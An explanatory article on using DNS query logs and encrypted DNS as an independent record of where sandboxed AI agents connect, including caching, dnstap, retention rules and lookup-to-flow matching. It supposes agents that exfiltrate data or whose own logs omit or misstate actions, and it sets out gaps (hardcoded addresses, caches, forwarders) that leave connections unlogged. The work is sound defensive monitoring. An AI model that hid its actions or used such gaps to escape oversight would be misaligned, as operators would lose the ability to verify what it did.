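# DNS query logs and encrypted DNS as a record of where AI agents connect

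## How a program finds a host by name

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that network equipment needs to deliver traffic. Nearly every program that contacts another computer by name first sends a query to a DNS server, which can log the queries it receives. Network administrators have long used these logs to see what their machines were trying to reach. The logs can also serve as an easily collected record of an AI agent's destinations, kept outside the agent's own software. The usefulness of that record depends a good deal on how a lookup works.

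### Why an agent's own log is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or web requests. Its user sets a goal, often in ordinary language, and the agent then plans and acts with much less oversight or help from people (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A coding agent's goal may be to fix a failing test or upgrade a piece of shared code. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system for confining such agents, notes that even small jobs like these need network access, because the agent has to install packages and call its model. Data can also leave through that network access.

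Operators often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container. Egress is traffic that leaves a sandbox or a network. An operator who blocks all egress also blocks the package registry, the server from which programmers download shared code. Some traffic therefore usually has to go out, and somebody may later need to know where it went. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a run and after it.

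An AI agent's own software keeps a log, but Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that by default nothing else records each action, so there is nothing to check the log against. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered an entry since someone signed it, but they can't reveal an action the software never logged. In an example Zhao invented, an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails and passes every check, while the company's mail gateway has recorded four.

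*Hearsay* (2026) provides some experimental support for the worry. Researchers ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses (the programs that drive the model and record what it does) and gave the records to AI models and a panel of people to examine. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but when the researchers altered records, even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks, and in all sixteen only the harness wrote the record.

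Logs can have gaps even when the agent is honest. A harness may accurately log the command "install this package" but have no entry for the servers the installer then contacted. A second record, kept on a machine the agent does not control, can fill that kind of gap. A DNS server is one machine that could keep it.

### Names, addresses and ports

A host is a computer on a network. Each host that others can reach has at least one IP address. In IPv4, the older and still common form, the address is a 32-bit number written as four smaller numbers, such as 192.0.2.10. IPv6, the newer form, uses 128 bits. One host may offer several services, so a connection also specifies a port number, which identifies the service, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic or 53 for ordinary DNS.

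When a program opens a connection, the operating system receives only an address and a port. These are enough to deliver traffic, but an observer can learn little from them. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks a coding agent's requests to the operating system, runs into this problem because an agent installing a package and an agent sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. A host's address can also change while its name stays the same, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared clusters of machines, recommends writing egress rules using host names.

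A domain name is a series of labels separated by dots, with the highest level on the right. In packages.example.com, "com" is the top-level domain, "example" is a domain that some organisation has registered under it, and "packages" is a name that organisation has created within its own domain. Above the top-level domains is the root, which people normally leave out when they write a name. The names form a tree, and whoever controls a branch can add names below it without asking anyone higher up.

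It was not always so. In the early internet a single office, the Network Information Center, kept every host's name and address in one file called HOSTS.TXT, and every host fetched copies of it. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Names*, explains why this could not last: the total traffic needed to distribute a new version grew with the square of the number of hosts. (Twice as many hosts means twice as many copies of a file that is itself twice as long.) Local organisations also had to wait for the central office before a change of theirs became visible to everyone else. Mockapetris (1983), in *Domain names*, had set out a first version of the replacement. The design in use today dates from the two standards of November 1987, RFC 1034 and RFC 1035. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their standards.)

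*Domain Implementation and Specification* (Mockapetris, 1987) defines the format of DNS messages and assigns them port 53. It recommends UDP for ordinary questions, which sends short single messages without first setting up a connection. It also allows TCP, which does set one up. The questions and answers travel unencrypted over both.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose an agent in a sandbox runs an installer that has to download a package from packages.example.com (an invented registry), and that no machine involved has looked up the name recently. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) traces a lookup of this kind, and the installer's would go as follows.

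1. The installer hands the name to a stub resolver. This is client software, usually part of the operating system though some applications bring their own, and it cannot find the answer alone. It has the address of a server that can.
2. The stub resolver sends that server, the recursive resolver, a question: what is the IPv4 address of packages.example.com?
3. The recursive resolver finds nothing in its cache, so it asks one of the root servers, whose addresses come with its software. The root server does not hold the answer. It replies with a referral, which lists the servers responsible for .com.
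4. The recursive resolver puts the question to a .com server and receives another referral, this time to the servers for example.com.
5. It asks one of those. This server is authoritative for example.com, meaning that it holds the data for that domain itself, and it returns the address 192.0.2.10 along with a time to live (TTL) of, say, 300 seconds.
6. The recursive resolver stores the answer and passes it to the stub resolver, which gives the address to the installer.
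7. Only now does the installer open a connection to 192.0.2.10 on port 443 and ask for the package.

The exchange often takes a small fraction of a second and need not involve the agent. The agent's command contained a name, which the installer and the operating system looked up.

The recursive resolver (hereafter "the resolver") receives both the full name being looked up and the network address of the machine that queried it directly. The authoritative servers normally receive the question from the resolver's address, so they cannot tell which machine originally asked. In many networks, the machine that queries the resolver is a forwarder, a DNS server that passes its clients' questions on to another resolver. Hoffman and Fujiwara (2024) note in *DNS Terminology* that forwarders now often sit between stub resolvers and recursive resolvers.

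A machine can be configured to use a resolver run by the company whose network it is on, an internet provider, or a public service such as Google's. Only the organisation that runs the resolver can read its log, unless it shares the log with someone else.

### What the answer can contain

DNS servers store their data as records, each with a type. The installer's question above was for an A record, which holds an IPv4 address. An AAAA record holds an IPv6 address. Many programs request both types before they connect, so a single download can produce two questions about the same name.

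A CNAME record marks the name in the question as an alias for another name, which the resolver must then look up. Organisations often use one when they pay a content delivery network, a company with servers in many places, to distribute their files. The lookup of packages.example.com might return a CNAME record that points to registry.cdn.example.net, and the resolver would then look up the address of that name, going through the .net servers if it had nothing useful in its cache. The installer then connects to one of the delivery network's machines, which may serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same address. The name in the original question is therefore a much better guide than the address to what the installer was trying to fetch.

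If a name does not exist, the server returns the response code NXDOMAIN. This happens with mistyped names and with names that a language model has made up. The resolver can still log the query, even though the program has no address to connect to. The server does not return NXDOMAIN when a name exists but has no record of the requested type, as when a program asks for the IPv6 address of a host that has only an IPv4 one.

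### Caches and the time to live

Without caching, every lookup would go through all seven steps, and the root servers would have to take part in each one. A domain's administrator sets a TTL on each record, the number of seconds others may reuse it before they should ask again. A TTL of zero forbids reuse. In 1987, Mockapetris thought TTLs on the order of days would suit the typical host, but he allowed for much shorter ones where an administrator expected a change.

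RFC 1034 gives an example of a cached record's time to live (TTL) counting down. An authoritative server answers a query about the host SRI-NIC.ARPA with addresses that have a TTL of 86,400 seconds, or one day. Another server returns the same addresses from its cache with 1,777 seconds left. If both copies started with the same TTL, the cached one was about 23 and a half hours old.

The TTL is the maximum time a cache should keep a record, but software does not always follow it. Hoffman and Fujiwara mention that a cache's operator may shorten the TTL, and that some servers are known to keep certain records after it expires. Resolvers can also cache failures, so a second query for a name that did not exist a moment ago may get another NXDOMAIN without a new search.

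The answer to a DNS query can be cached by the application, the operating system or the resolver. Browsers, for example, have their own caches, and Wicinski warns that application caches may ignore the TTL. The operating system may have a cache that all programs on the machine share. Wicinski describes stub resolvers as typically having no cache, but this varies. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, uses a DNS cache and has to allow for names that are no longer in it.

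A resolver that answers from its own cache still receives the query and can log it. When the application or the operating system already has the address, no query leaves the machine, so the resolver's log will have fewer entries than there were connections.

### Questions and contact

The installer's connection on port 443 uses HTTPS, which is the web protocol HTTP encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security). TLS hides the content of requests and responses, including which file the installer asked for, from anyone watching the network. It leaves the IP address and port visible, and often the host name, since many programs still send the name unencrypted while setting up the connection.

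The DNS exchange happens before the download and is separate from it, so TLS on the download does not protect it. Wicinski wrote in 2021 that almost all DNS traffic was still unencrypted, although encrypted forms of DNS had existed for some years and were spreading.

The separation between lookup and connection makes a resolver log possible, but it is also the log's basic weakness. Zhao's mail gateway provides a reliable record because every external email has to pass through it. A package download does not pass through the resolver, which only supplies an address, and the traffic that follows may take a quite different path through the network. Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) write in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, that almost all requests and connections in a modern organisation rely on DNS servers. That seems right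 for ordinary traffic, but it does not establish whether a particular program looked up a name before a particular connection, or connected after a particular lookup.

A DNS lookup and a connection to the host can each happen without the other. Browsers look up names in advance in case the user clicks on a link, and Wicinski notes that merely opening a web page stored on one's own disk may trigger DNS queries. A firewall may also block the connection after the resolver has given out the address. Conversely, an installer with 192.0.2.10 written into its configuration file could fetch the same package from the same server without querying any resolver.

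## Resolver logs: what they record and what they cost

A resolver can answer queries without logging them. Administrators traditionally turned on query logging to find faults, such as a mistyped server name or a machine sending the same query thousands of times an hour. The logs became evidence later, mostly through work on malicious software.

### From fault-finding to evidence

Malicious programs often contained the name of a control server, which they looked up before connecting to its address and waiting for instructions. *Passive DNS Replication* (Weimer, 2005) explains that defenders needed that name so that they could ask a DNS administrator to remove it. But they usually noticed an infection after the lookup, when the traffic contained only an address. DNS's reverse lookup, from address to name, was little help because it relies on separate records that nobody has to keep up to date.

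Weimer's solution was to record DNS data in bulk and search it afterwards. One way was to have resolvers log their queries. An operator would not need to know in advance what to look for, and could warn customers whose machines sent suspicious queries. But someone would have to reconfigure every server, the logs would be repetitive, and each entry would be tied to a customer's address, which Weimer considered a privacy problem.

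Weimer therefore wrote dnslogger, which copied DNS packets from the network and stored each distinct record once, with the times it first and last appeared. Because it discarded repeats, it could cover networks of tens of thousands of hosts on modest hardware. He called the method "passive DNS replication", and admits that he chose the name mainly to avoid more controversial words such as "sniffing" and "monitoring".

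Edmonds, in *ISC Passive DNS*, dates the first passive DNS installation to 2004 and others to 2006 and 2007. The 2006 installation was at the University of Auckland, where researchers wanted to find the domains that controlled networks of infected machines. They soon found that the data also exposed spam and domains registered to catch typing errors, according to *Passive Monitoring of DNS Anomalies*. The DNS engineer Paul Vixie told a meeting of network operators that police forces had adopted the method too.

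Lendl's *Passive DNS* gives an example of a short passive DNS record, in which www.google.at pointed to 173.194.35.184. The collectors first saw that record in October 2012, last saw it in March 2014, and counted 40,760 requests for it. Such a record is useful for finding out where a name used to point, but it doesn't show who looked it up. Anyone investigating an AI agent needs to know that too, which requires a log with client addresses.

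### dnstap and a sample entry

For years, DNS queries were easier to log than replies. In 2014, Linux Pro Magazine's *DNS logging and tools* reported that BIND, a widely used DNS server program, had no built-in way to log replies, and recommended capturing the packets instead.

Packet capture also has problems, which Edmonds lists in *dnstap*. UDP responses can be forged, and large messages may arrive in fragments that the capturing software has to reassemble. The software must also work out which part of the DNS tree the resolver was asking about, to tell whether the server that replied had authority over the name. The resolver already has all this information, so Edmonds's alternative was to have the DNS server itself write out the messages it handles.

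The resulting format is dnstap, a compact binary format whose schema file, Farsight Security's *dnstap.proto*, dates from 2013 and 2014. Each entry can hold the original DNS message, the time, the addresses and ports at both ends, and the transport protocol. A label shows whether the server exchanged the message with a client or another DNS server. Several server programs support dnstap, but an administrator may have to set it up. According to ISC's *Using DNSTAP with BIND*, BIND gained general support in version 9.11 but must be both compiled and configured for it.

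The table below shows how a decoded entry for the installer's lookup of packages.example.com might look. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | CLIENT_RESPONSE | The server's reply to a client, which also repeats the question |
| Query time | 2026-12-01 14:03:07.412 UTC | When the question arrived |
| Client address and port | 10.20.0.15, port 47112 | The machine that sent the question, and a temporary port on it |
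| Transport | UDP | How the message travelled |
| Name | packages.example.com | The full host name, without any file or page |
| Type | A | A request for an IPv4 address |
| Response code | NOERROR | The server reported no error; NXDOMAIN would mean no such name |
| Answer | 192.0.2.10, TTL 300 | The address the client could now use, and for how many seconds |

The entry does not identify the program that made the query. The installer, the agent's browser and a background update checker would all appear as 10.20.0.15. The entry also does not record the agent's task, so an investigator has to get that from the harness's log.

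### What the answers add

Some query logs contain only the first part of this entry, up to the name and type. They can still show that a machine looked up packages.example.com at 14:03, which is sometimes enough. But firewall logs typically list connections by address, so an investigator comparing the two logs needs to know which address the name resolved to. The recorded answer gives that address, 192.0.2.10. Without it, the investigator has to look the name up again, and the address may have changed.

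The addresses behind a name often change. In *Security Monitoring of DNS traffic*, Zdrnja (2006) found "fast flux" domains in Auckland's traffic, whose operators keep changing the addresses to make the domains harder to shut down. Content delivery networks also change their answers as part of normal operation, and may give different answers to resolvers in different places. DNS keeps no history of these answers. A passive DNS database may have an old answer, but only if one of its sensors saw it.

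A log that records only queries doesn't show whether a lookup returned an address or ended in NXDOMAIN. A resolver that blocks a name for security reasons generally returns NXDOMAIN too, so a log that also records responses can contain evidence that the agent never got an address.

A recorded answer may be false if an attacker forged it. Weimer's software stored even obviously bogus responses because some machine might have acted on them. A resolver log is likewise more useful as evidence if it preserves the answer the client actually received.

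### One collection point and few bytes

The strongest practical argument for logging DNS queries is that most of the equipment is already in place. Rose and colleagues point out that every type of client uses DNS, whether in an office, in a cloud or inside a household device. An operator can therefore log many kinds of machines by configuring a resolver, without installing anything on them. One log can cover several AI agent harnesses, and any installers and scripts the agents run, as long as their lookups reach that resolver.

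Logging an agent's DNS queries doesn't require decrypting its web traffic. To read HTTPS requests, an operator has to put a decrypting proxy in their path and configure each program to trust it, which some programs don't allow. A resolver can log DNS queries even if the client encrypts them, because it has to decrypt them to find the answers.

The entries are small. As an illustration with invented round numbers, take 1,000 agents that each make 5,000 queries a day, and a resolver that stores 200 bytes per query:

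1,000 × 5,000 × 200 bytes = 1,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 GB a day.

At that rate a year of logs would take up 365 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Two hundred bytes is a fair allowance for a compact format. *Who Resolves Your DNS?* (Thiagarajan and Bustamante, 2026) reports tests in which responses, which normally repeat the question, were about 95 to 98 bytes. A wordy text format could need several times as much. The figure of 5,000 queries is only a guess, and an agent that browses the web all day could easily exceed it.

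The same study ran its tests on DNS traffic recorded at a university during its busiest ten minutes. The recording contained 2,616,894 queries for 106,102 different names, or roughly 4,360 queries a second. The thousand hypothetical agents would average 58 a second. At 200 bytes per query, the recording would take up about 520 MB, half of what the agents would produce in a day. An organisation that can log its whole network's queries should have little trouble logging those from its agents as well.

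### Load, storage and privacy

Rose and colleagues warn that logging all DNS traffic can use a lot of resources and, if done inefficiently, can affect the performance and availability of the DNS service. They suggest using an efficient format such as dnstap, using a cloud service, or logging only some of the traffic.

Disk space is often the smaller part of the storage bill. Security teams usually send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which indexes them for searching and raises alerts, and suppliers often charge by the volume of data. Government guidance from May 2025, *Priority Logs for SIEM Ingestion*, cautions that the volume of DNS logs may overshadow the importance of what they contain, and discourages "logging for the sake of logging". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a design for government logging in August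 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the agency considers it costly and brittle to feed everything into one analysis platform, and warns against letting that platform hold the only lasting copy.

Resolver logs also raise privacy concerns, because they can show that someone at a particular machine looked up a clinic, a trade union or a recruitment agency. Lendl prefers to collect data on the far side of the resolver, where only the public answer and the time need to be stored. Vixie's slides describe data collected there as free of personally identifiable information. That is mostly right, though people sometimes put user names or customer numbers into host names.

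An operator who collects data that way also loses the client address, and so can't tell one agent from another. In a sandbox that runs only an agent, the privacy objection is weaker because no person browses from it, although the lookups may still reveal what the user asked for. On a developer's laptop, the person and the agent normally share an address, so a log of the agent's lookups also records the developer's.

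### Where to take the log

Lendl distinguishes between collecting DNS data before the resolver and collecting it after. Forwarders complicate this distinction because the resolver may never see the original client's address.

| Where the record is made | Client address in the record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| At the first DNS server the machine queries | The machine's own, unless something on the way rewrites it | Each site or cluster may need its own log |
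| At a resolver behind a forwarder | Often only the forwarder's | The individual machine |
| Between the resolver and the authoritative servers | The resolver's | Clients, and every lookup answered from the resolver's cache |

Suppose forty sandboxes send their DNS queries through one forwarder to a resolver run by the company's head office, and one sandbox looks up a suspicious name. The resolver's log may list only the forwarder as the source, so any of the forty could have sent the query. A log on the forwarder would show which one did.

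Rose and colleagues describe the same trade-off for DNS filters. Equipment near the internet can be concentrated in fewer places, which may save money but may sacrifice visibility of the clients. Equipment near the clients is best for attributing activity but may cost more. They also list the difficulty of tracing queries to their sources quickly and accurately as a disadvantage of cloud-based services. An organisation can use both a local forwarder that keeps the client addresses and a cloud service that does the heavier analysis.

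### Who runs the resolver

All this assumes that the operator knows which resolver its machines use. Thiagarajan and Bustamante tested how well that assumption holds on the wider internet, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices called probes. They had each probe look up a name under a domain they controlled. RIPE Atlas recorded the address of the resolver that the probe queried, and their authoritative server replied with the address from which the query reached it. Together, the two addresses showed them both ends of the path, but nothing in between.

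The measurements covered up to 190 countries in four runs between January 2023 and October 2025. In the last run, the probe and the resolver it queried were in different autonomous systems in 6,622 of 16,636 observations (39.8%). An autonomous system is a group of networks with a common routing policy, usually run by one organisation such as an internet provider.

The figure is a lower bound. In 6,713 of the observations, the resolver had a private address, the kind that home routers and office servers use on a local network. A private address doesn't show which autonomous system the resolver is in, so the researchers counted these cases as no crossing. Among resolvers with public addresses and known networks, 65.6% were in a different autonomous system from the probe.

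The 39.8% includes people who set their computers to use Google's public resolver directly, even if no other DNS server stands between them, so it is not a count of hidden forwarders. In 91.7% of the observations with a public resolver address, the two ends of the path had different addresses. This would also happen if a provider's resolver received queries on one address and sent them from another. The study did not measure AI agents, and its probes sit mostly in home broadband and business networks.

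The study shows that the resolver, and therefore the log, often belongs to another network. For the big public resolver services, the resolver was also outside the probe's country in a quarter of the cases that the researchers could locate, which may affect who can lawfully obtain the log. An operator that accepts whatever resolver a network supplies may have no right to see the log entries about its own machines.

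Thiagarajan and Bustamante propose a mechanism called RESOLVER-PATH. Each participating resolver adds its identity to an extra field in the DNS message before forwarding the query, and the client receives the full list with the answer. They added the feature to three common resolver programs, including BIND, where it took 153 lines of code. In cloud tests, turning it on reduced median throughput by only 0.9%, but raised processor use by as much as 17% in one configuration.

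They also built a separate diagnostic query that follows the configured route one resolver at a time. In 57% of paired trials, its path differed from the one an ordinary answer had taken. This can happen, for example, when a resolver has a cached answer and replies without forwarding the query. The configured route is therefore a poor guide to where a particular query went.

An operator could use RESOLVER-PATH to check that a sandbox's lookups reach the resolver whose log it plans to rely on. The operator could not use the reported list to rule out other resolvers along the way, because participation is voluntary and a server that doesn't participate may ignore or remove the extra field. An optional signed version lets the client verify that the reported entries are authentic, fresh and in order, but not that the list is complete.

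### From an address to a machine

Even a log taken close to the client identifies the client only by address, and that address may belong to one sandbox at two o'clock and another at three. Rose and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep a history of which asset held which address. On many networks this means keeping records of the leases issued by DHCP (Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol), the system that assigns addresses for a limited time. CIS's *Security Event Primer* treats both DHCP and DNS logging as part of the bare minimum. Where a cluster manager assigns addresses to containers, an operator needs the cluster manager's record of those assignments.

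The NIST guide also recommends integrating DNS logs with other system logs, so that investigators can connect a lookup with a cloud workload or with what a device or user was doing at the time. For an agent, the harness's log is an obvious choice. If the harness logs an install command at 14:03:06 and the resolver logs a query from the same sandbox a second later, the two records support each other, provided the clocks agree.

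Rose and colleagues recommend always logging queries and responses for domains that a protective DNS service has classed as malicious or unauthorised. They say an organisation may drop entries for "known secure" domains, such as its own, before sending the rest to a SIEM, but should still keep a complete log for later forensic work. This is slightly at odds with their suggestion of logging selectively to reduce the server's load. An organisation can do both if the server first writes everything to cheap storage and the entries are filtered afterwards.

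The complete copy matters a good deal for agents. Somebody has to list the safe domains before anything has gone wrong, and the list will probably include the package registries and code-hosting sites that agents use all day. An agent can also send data out through these sites. If the only surviving log omits them, an investigator can't even establish when the agent looked them up.

### How long to keep it

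For nearly five years the US government had a detailed rule on DNS logging. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31, Young (2021), *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*. It required federal agencies to log the addresses and ports at both ends of a DNS exchange, the date and time, and the content of queries, responses and errors for all record types. Agencies had to keep these logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search.

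The memorandum also required agencies to log DNS requests made over encrypted connections and to be able to identify quickly which host had sent each query. It listed these requirements under "Passive DNS", although passive DNS as Weimer practised it omits the client.

Those periods no longer apply. Memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), rescinded the old memorandum with immediate effect on 22 May 2026. Vought's reason was that some of the old requirements, including keeping vast amounts of data without clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Compliance had been poor, with 20 of 23 agencies missing the deadline for the top level, according to government auditors cited in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

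Under the new baseline, agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Vought's memorandum does not mention DNS logs by name. Agencies must collect whatever logs they need for listed purposes, such as determining the source and destination addresses of traffic, and each agency sets out the details in its own logging plan. The memorandum is not entirely consistent about the retention periods. The level agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's design requires only three months of searchable logs, and the six-month figure appears one level higher.

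Neither memorandum binds a private company that runs AI agents, though CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to compare themselves with its design. For the imaginary fleet of 1,000 agents, the old rule would have required keeping about 900 GB, if the 18-month period began when the 12-month period ended. The new rule would require keeping 365 GB, about half of it ready to search. At that scale, privacy is a better reason to delete entries early than saving disk space.

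## Matching lookups to connections: what the log misses

An investigator can use a complete resolver log and a history of which sandbox held which address to list the names a sandbox looked up. The resolver log doesn't show where the sandbox then connected, but many networks record that separately. Firewalls and routers can write flow logs, in which each entry (a flow) gives a connection's start time, the addresses and ports at both ends, and the number of bytes sent. If a logged lookup preceded every connection, the investigator could match a host name to every flow.

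Researchers have tried to match DNS lookups to connections on home, mobile and university networks. The share of connections they couldn't match to a name ranged from under 2% to nearly half, depending on the network and how strictly they matched.

### The matching procedure

Suppose client c connects to address d at time t. The investigator searches the resolver log for an answer that accounts for the connection. Hageman, Kidmose and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Challenges of Blocking Unnamed Network Traffic*, require such an answer to meet three conditions:

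1. The answer went to c.
2. It contained d.
3. It arrived before t, and its TTL had not run out by t.

If the answer arrived at time s with a TTL of T seconds, the last condition is s ≤ t < s + T. When several answers qualify, the usual choice is the latest, and the connection takes the name in that answer's question. When none qualifies, the connection is unexplained, which means only that this log contains no qualifying answer.

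In the invented log entry for the installer, 10.20.0.15 received the address 192.0.2.10 for packages.example.com at 14:03:07, with a TTL of 300 seconds, so the answer was valid until 14:08:07. Connections from 10.20.0.15 to 192.0.2.10 at 14:03:08 and 14:07 match packages.example.com. A connection at 14:09 matches no valid lookup unless the sandbox looked the name up again, even if the installer had just reused the address it already had.

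The procedure also requires the client address c to be the same in both logs, and it may not be. Many networks have a device that replaces the addresses of all the machines behind it with a single shared one, so a flow log taken beyond that device shows the same address for all of them. A machine may also query its resolver over IPv4 and then connect to the host over IPv6, in which case the two logs contain different client addresses for it.

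Later studies took the method from *DNS to the Rescue* (Bermudez, Mellia and colleagues, 2012). Its program, DN-Hunter, copied DNS answers from the network and used them to label flows as they began. It kept the answers in a fixed-length list and overwrote the oldest, so it didn't check TTLs. People still build tools on the idea, including an open-source one that Davies (2026) announced on RIPE Labs in April.

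### How many connections have a matching lookup

Bermudez and colleagues ran DN-Hunter on five recordings made in 2011 at internet providers in Europe and North America, each covering thousands of customers for between three and 24 hours. On the four fixed-line recordings, it found a name for 90 to 97% of unencrypted web connections and 84 to 96% of TLS connections. Most of the misses came near the start, when customers' computers still had DNS answers cached from before the recording began. In the last hour, the share of connections named was close to 100%.

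DN-Hunter found names for a smaller share of connections in the mobile recording, about 75%. The researchers suspected that some phones sent their traffic through tunnels, and that others had looked up a name elsewhere before moving into the monitored area. On the fixed lines, DN-Hunter found names for no more than 1% of the connections made by peer-to-peer programs, which connect users' computers directly to each other.

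*Putting DNS in Context* (Allman, 2020) analyzes 9.2 million DNS lookups and 11.2 million connections, recorded over a week in February 2019 from about 100 homes near an American university. For each connection, Allman measured how much earlier the matching DNS answer had arrived. If the gap was 100 milliseconds or less, he assumed that the program had been waiting for the answer.

| Where the address came from | Share of connections | New lookup just before the connection? |
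|---|---|---|
| No matching lookup | 7.2% | No |
| An earlier lookup that another connection had already used | 42.9% | No |
| An earlier lookup that nothing had used yet | 7.8% | No |
| A lookup answered from the resolver's cache | 26.3% | Yes |
| A lookup for which the resolver had to ask other servers | 15.7% | Yes |

Only about 42% of the connections came immediately after a DNS lookup, but more than 92% could be matched to a lookup at some earlier point. Of the 7.2% with no matching lookup, about four in five looked like peer-to-peer traffic. The remaining unmatched connections were only 1.3% of the total.

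For these figures, Allman accepted an expired answer when no valid one existed. About 22% of the connections in the table's second row and about 12% of those in the third relied on an expired answer. Rejecting expired answers would leave these connections unexplained too, raising the unexplained total from 7.2% to about 17.7%.

The newest large home measurement, *Internet Service Usage and Delivery As Seen From a Residential Network* (Yu, Koch and colleagues, 2025), found more unmatched traffic. It covered 943 apartments belonging to Columbia University in January 2024. No lookup was found for 17% of connections to servers, and those connections carried 10% of the traffic. A further 14% of connections started after the matching answer had expired, so the strict procedure would leave about 31% unmatched.

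Yu and colleagues compare their 17%, which excludes peer-to-peer connections, with Allman's 7%, which includes them. Allman's 1.3% also excludes them, so it is the closer comparison, and it makes the increase look much larger. But the two studies used different rules to identify peer-to-peer traffic and covered different residents, so it would be unwise to infer an exact trend from the figures.

Hageman and colleagues applied the strict procedure to a week of traffic through a Danish university's VPN, which carries remote users' traffic into the university's network. Of 36.8 million flows, 17.9 million (48.6%) had no matching lookup. The share was much lower for ordinary web traffic, at 17.6% for unencrypted flows and 20.6% for encrypted ones.

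Some of that 48.6% is a measurement artefact. The researchers recorded traffic in two-minute pieces, so a long connection could appear as several flows, the later ones starting after the TTL had expired. The VPN also gave users a new address each time they connected, so an answer sent to a user's old address could not match a connection from the new one.

At the other extreme, Tharayil, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Orphan Flows*, found that only 1.57% of outbound flows at a large American university went to an address without a name. They covered seven months and about 3.3 billion flow records a day, most of which they filtered out before matching. Their test was much looser, because a flow passed if its address appeared anywhere in the university's DNS data or in a separate collection of DNS records from across the internet, even if the connecting machine had not looked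 it up. This is a sensible way to find addresses with no known name, but it doesn't establish that a particular sandbox made the lookup, which a record of an agent's connections should show.

None of these studies measured AI agents, whose sandboxes would normally contain no file-sharing programs or household gadgets. The closest evidence comes from small tests in which Hageman and colleagues ran one task at a time in a container. A single web request produced one lookup and one matching connection. Firefox opened 44 connections to show Facebook, all of which matched, and 79 to play a YouTube video, all but one of which matched. Nmap, a program that tries one port after another to find out which are open, made 49,991 connections without any lookups. This limited evidence suggests that a sandbox doing ordinary work should have few unmatched connections, and that each would deserve more attention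 than on a university network.

### How caching thins out the log

If a program reuses a cached address within its TTL, the procedure still matches the connection to the earlier lookup. But the log doesn't record how often or when the program used the name.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose programs on a machine request the address of one name at random moments, at an average rate of r requests a minute, and that the machine has a cache that keeps each answer for T minutes. (The calculation assumes a Poisson process, in which each request arrives independently of the others.)

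Start with a request that finds the cache empty. The machine sends a query, which the resolver logs, and the cache holds the answer for the next T minutes. During that time an average of rT further requests arrive, and the cache answers them all. The next request after the answer expires starts the cycle again. Each cycle therefore contains one logged lookup and, on average, rT unlogged requests, so the share of requests that reaches the log is

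1 / (1 + rT).

At 10 requests a minute and a TTL of 5 minutes, rT (the request rate times the TTL) is 50, and the log records a lookup for one request in 51. An hour with 600 requests leaves about 12 entries.

| Requests for the name | TTL | rT | Share logged | Log entries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 5 minutes | 0.083 | 92% | 0.9 |
| 10 a minute | 30 seconds | 5 | 17% | 100 |
| 10 a minute | 5 minutes | 50 | 2% | about 12 |
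| 10 a minute | 1 hour | 600 | 0.2% | about 1 |

The top row is the encouraging one. A machine that seldom looks up a name will nearly always have to query the resolver, so an agent's only visit to an unfamiliar host will normally leave a log entry. A repeat visit to the package registry, after hundreds of others, probably won't, but this matters less because most investigations are about the unfamiliar host.

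Real caches can produce more or fewer lookups than the formula predicts. *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values*, a 2024 paper on how long servers should let others keep their records, also assumes an ideal cache and lists what that assumption leaves out, such as caches that fill up and discard records early. Early discards cause extra lookups. Answers from the resolver's cache do too, because part of their TTL has already elapsed when the client receives them.

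Clients that ignore the TTL have the opposite effect. When clients in Allman's data reused an expired answer, it was a median of 890 seconds (nearly 15 minutes) past its expiry. Agents also tend to work in bursts, whereas the formula assumes requests are spread out. An agent that makes all 600 requests within four minutes and then stops could leave a single log entry.

An investigator can reduce false gaps by starting the resolver log well before the flow log. Hageman and colleagues discarded their first day of flows because more than 99% of the records they had collected had a TTL of less than a day. If each task runs in a new sandbox with an empty cache, the resolver log can start when the sandbox does.

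### Shared caches and logging on the host

A cache shared by several machines also makes lookups harder to attribute. Suppose forty sandboxes use a forwarder that caches answers, and each sandbox, with no cache of its own, requests the same name 15 times an hour. Together they make 600 requests an hour, but with a TTL of 5 minutes, the forwarder passes only about 12 to the resolver. Those 12 queries can have come from at most 12 sandboxes, so the resolver's log for that hour contains nothing from at least 28 of the forty, even if the forwarder attaches the original client's address to every query it passes on.

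Logs collected upstream of the resolver lack client addresses and also omit any query the resolver answers from its cache. In the homes Allman studied, that cache supplied the answer for 62.6% of the connections that waited for a lookup.

*FlowDNS* (Maghsoudlou, Gasser and colleagues, 2022) matched DNS records to traffic flows at a large European internet provider. The DNS data didn't identify clients, so the matching used addresses alone, and it still found a name for 81.7% of the traffic by volume. Which client made each lookup hardly matters if, like the provider, you want to know which video services are filling a network, but it matters a great deal for tracing one sandbox.

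Logging on the host can recover the cached lookups. The operating system receives most programs' requests for names before it checks its cache, so software at that point can record each request even when no query leaves the machine. Sysmon, Microsoft's free monitoring tool for Windows, can log DNS requests whether or not the answer was cached, and it records which process made each one. On Linux, administrators can trace calls to the system's name-lookup functions. A host log could therefore distinguish the installer's lookups from the browser's, which a resolver log can't.

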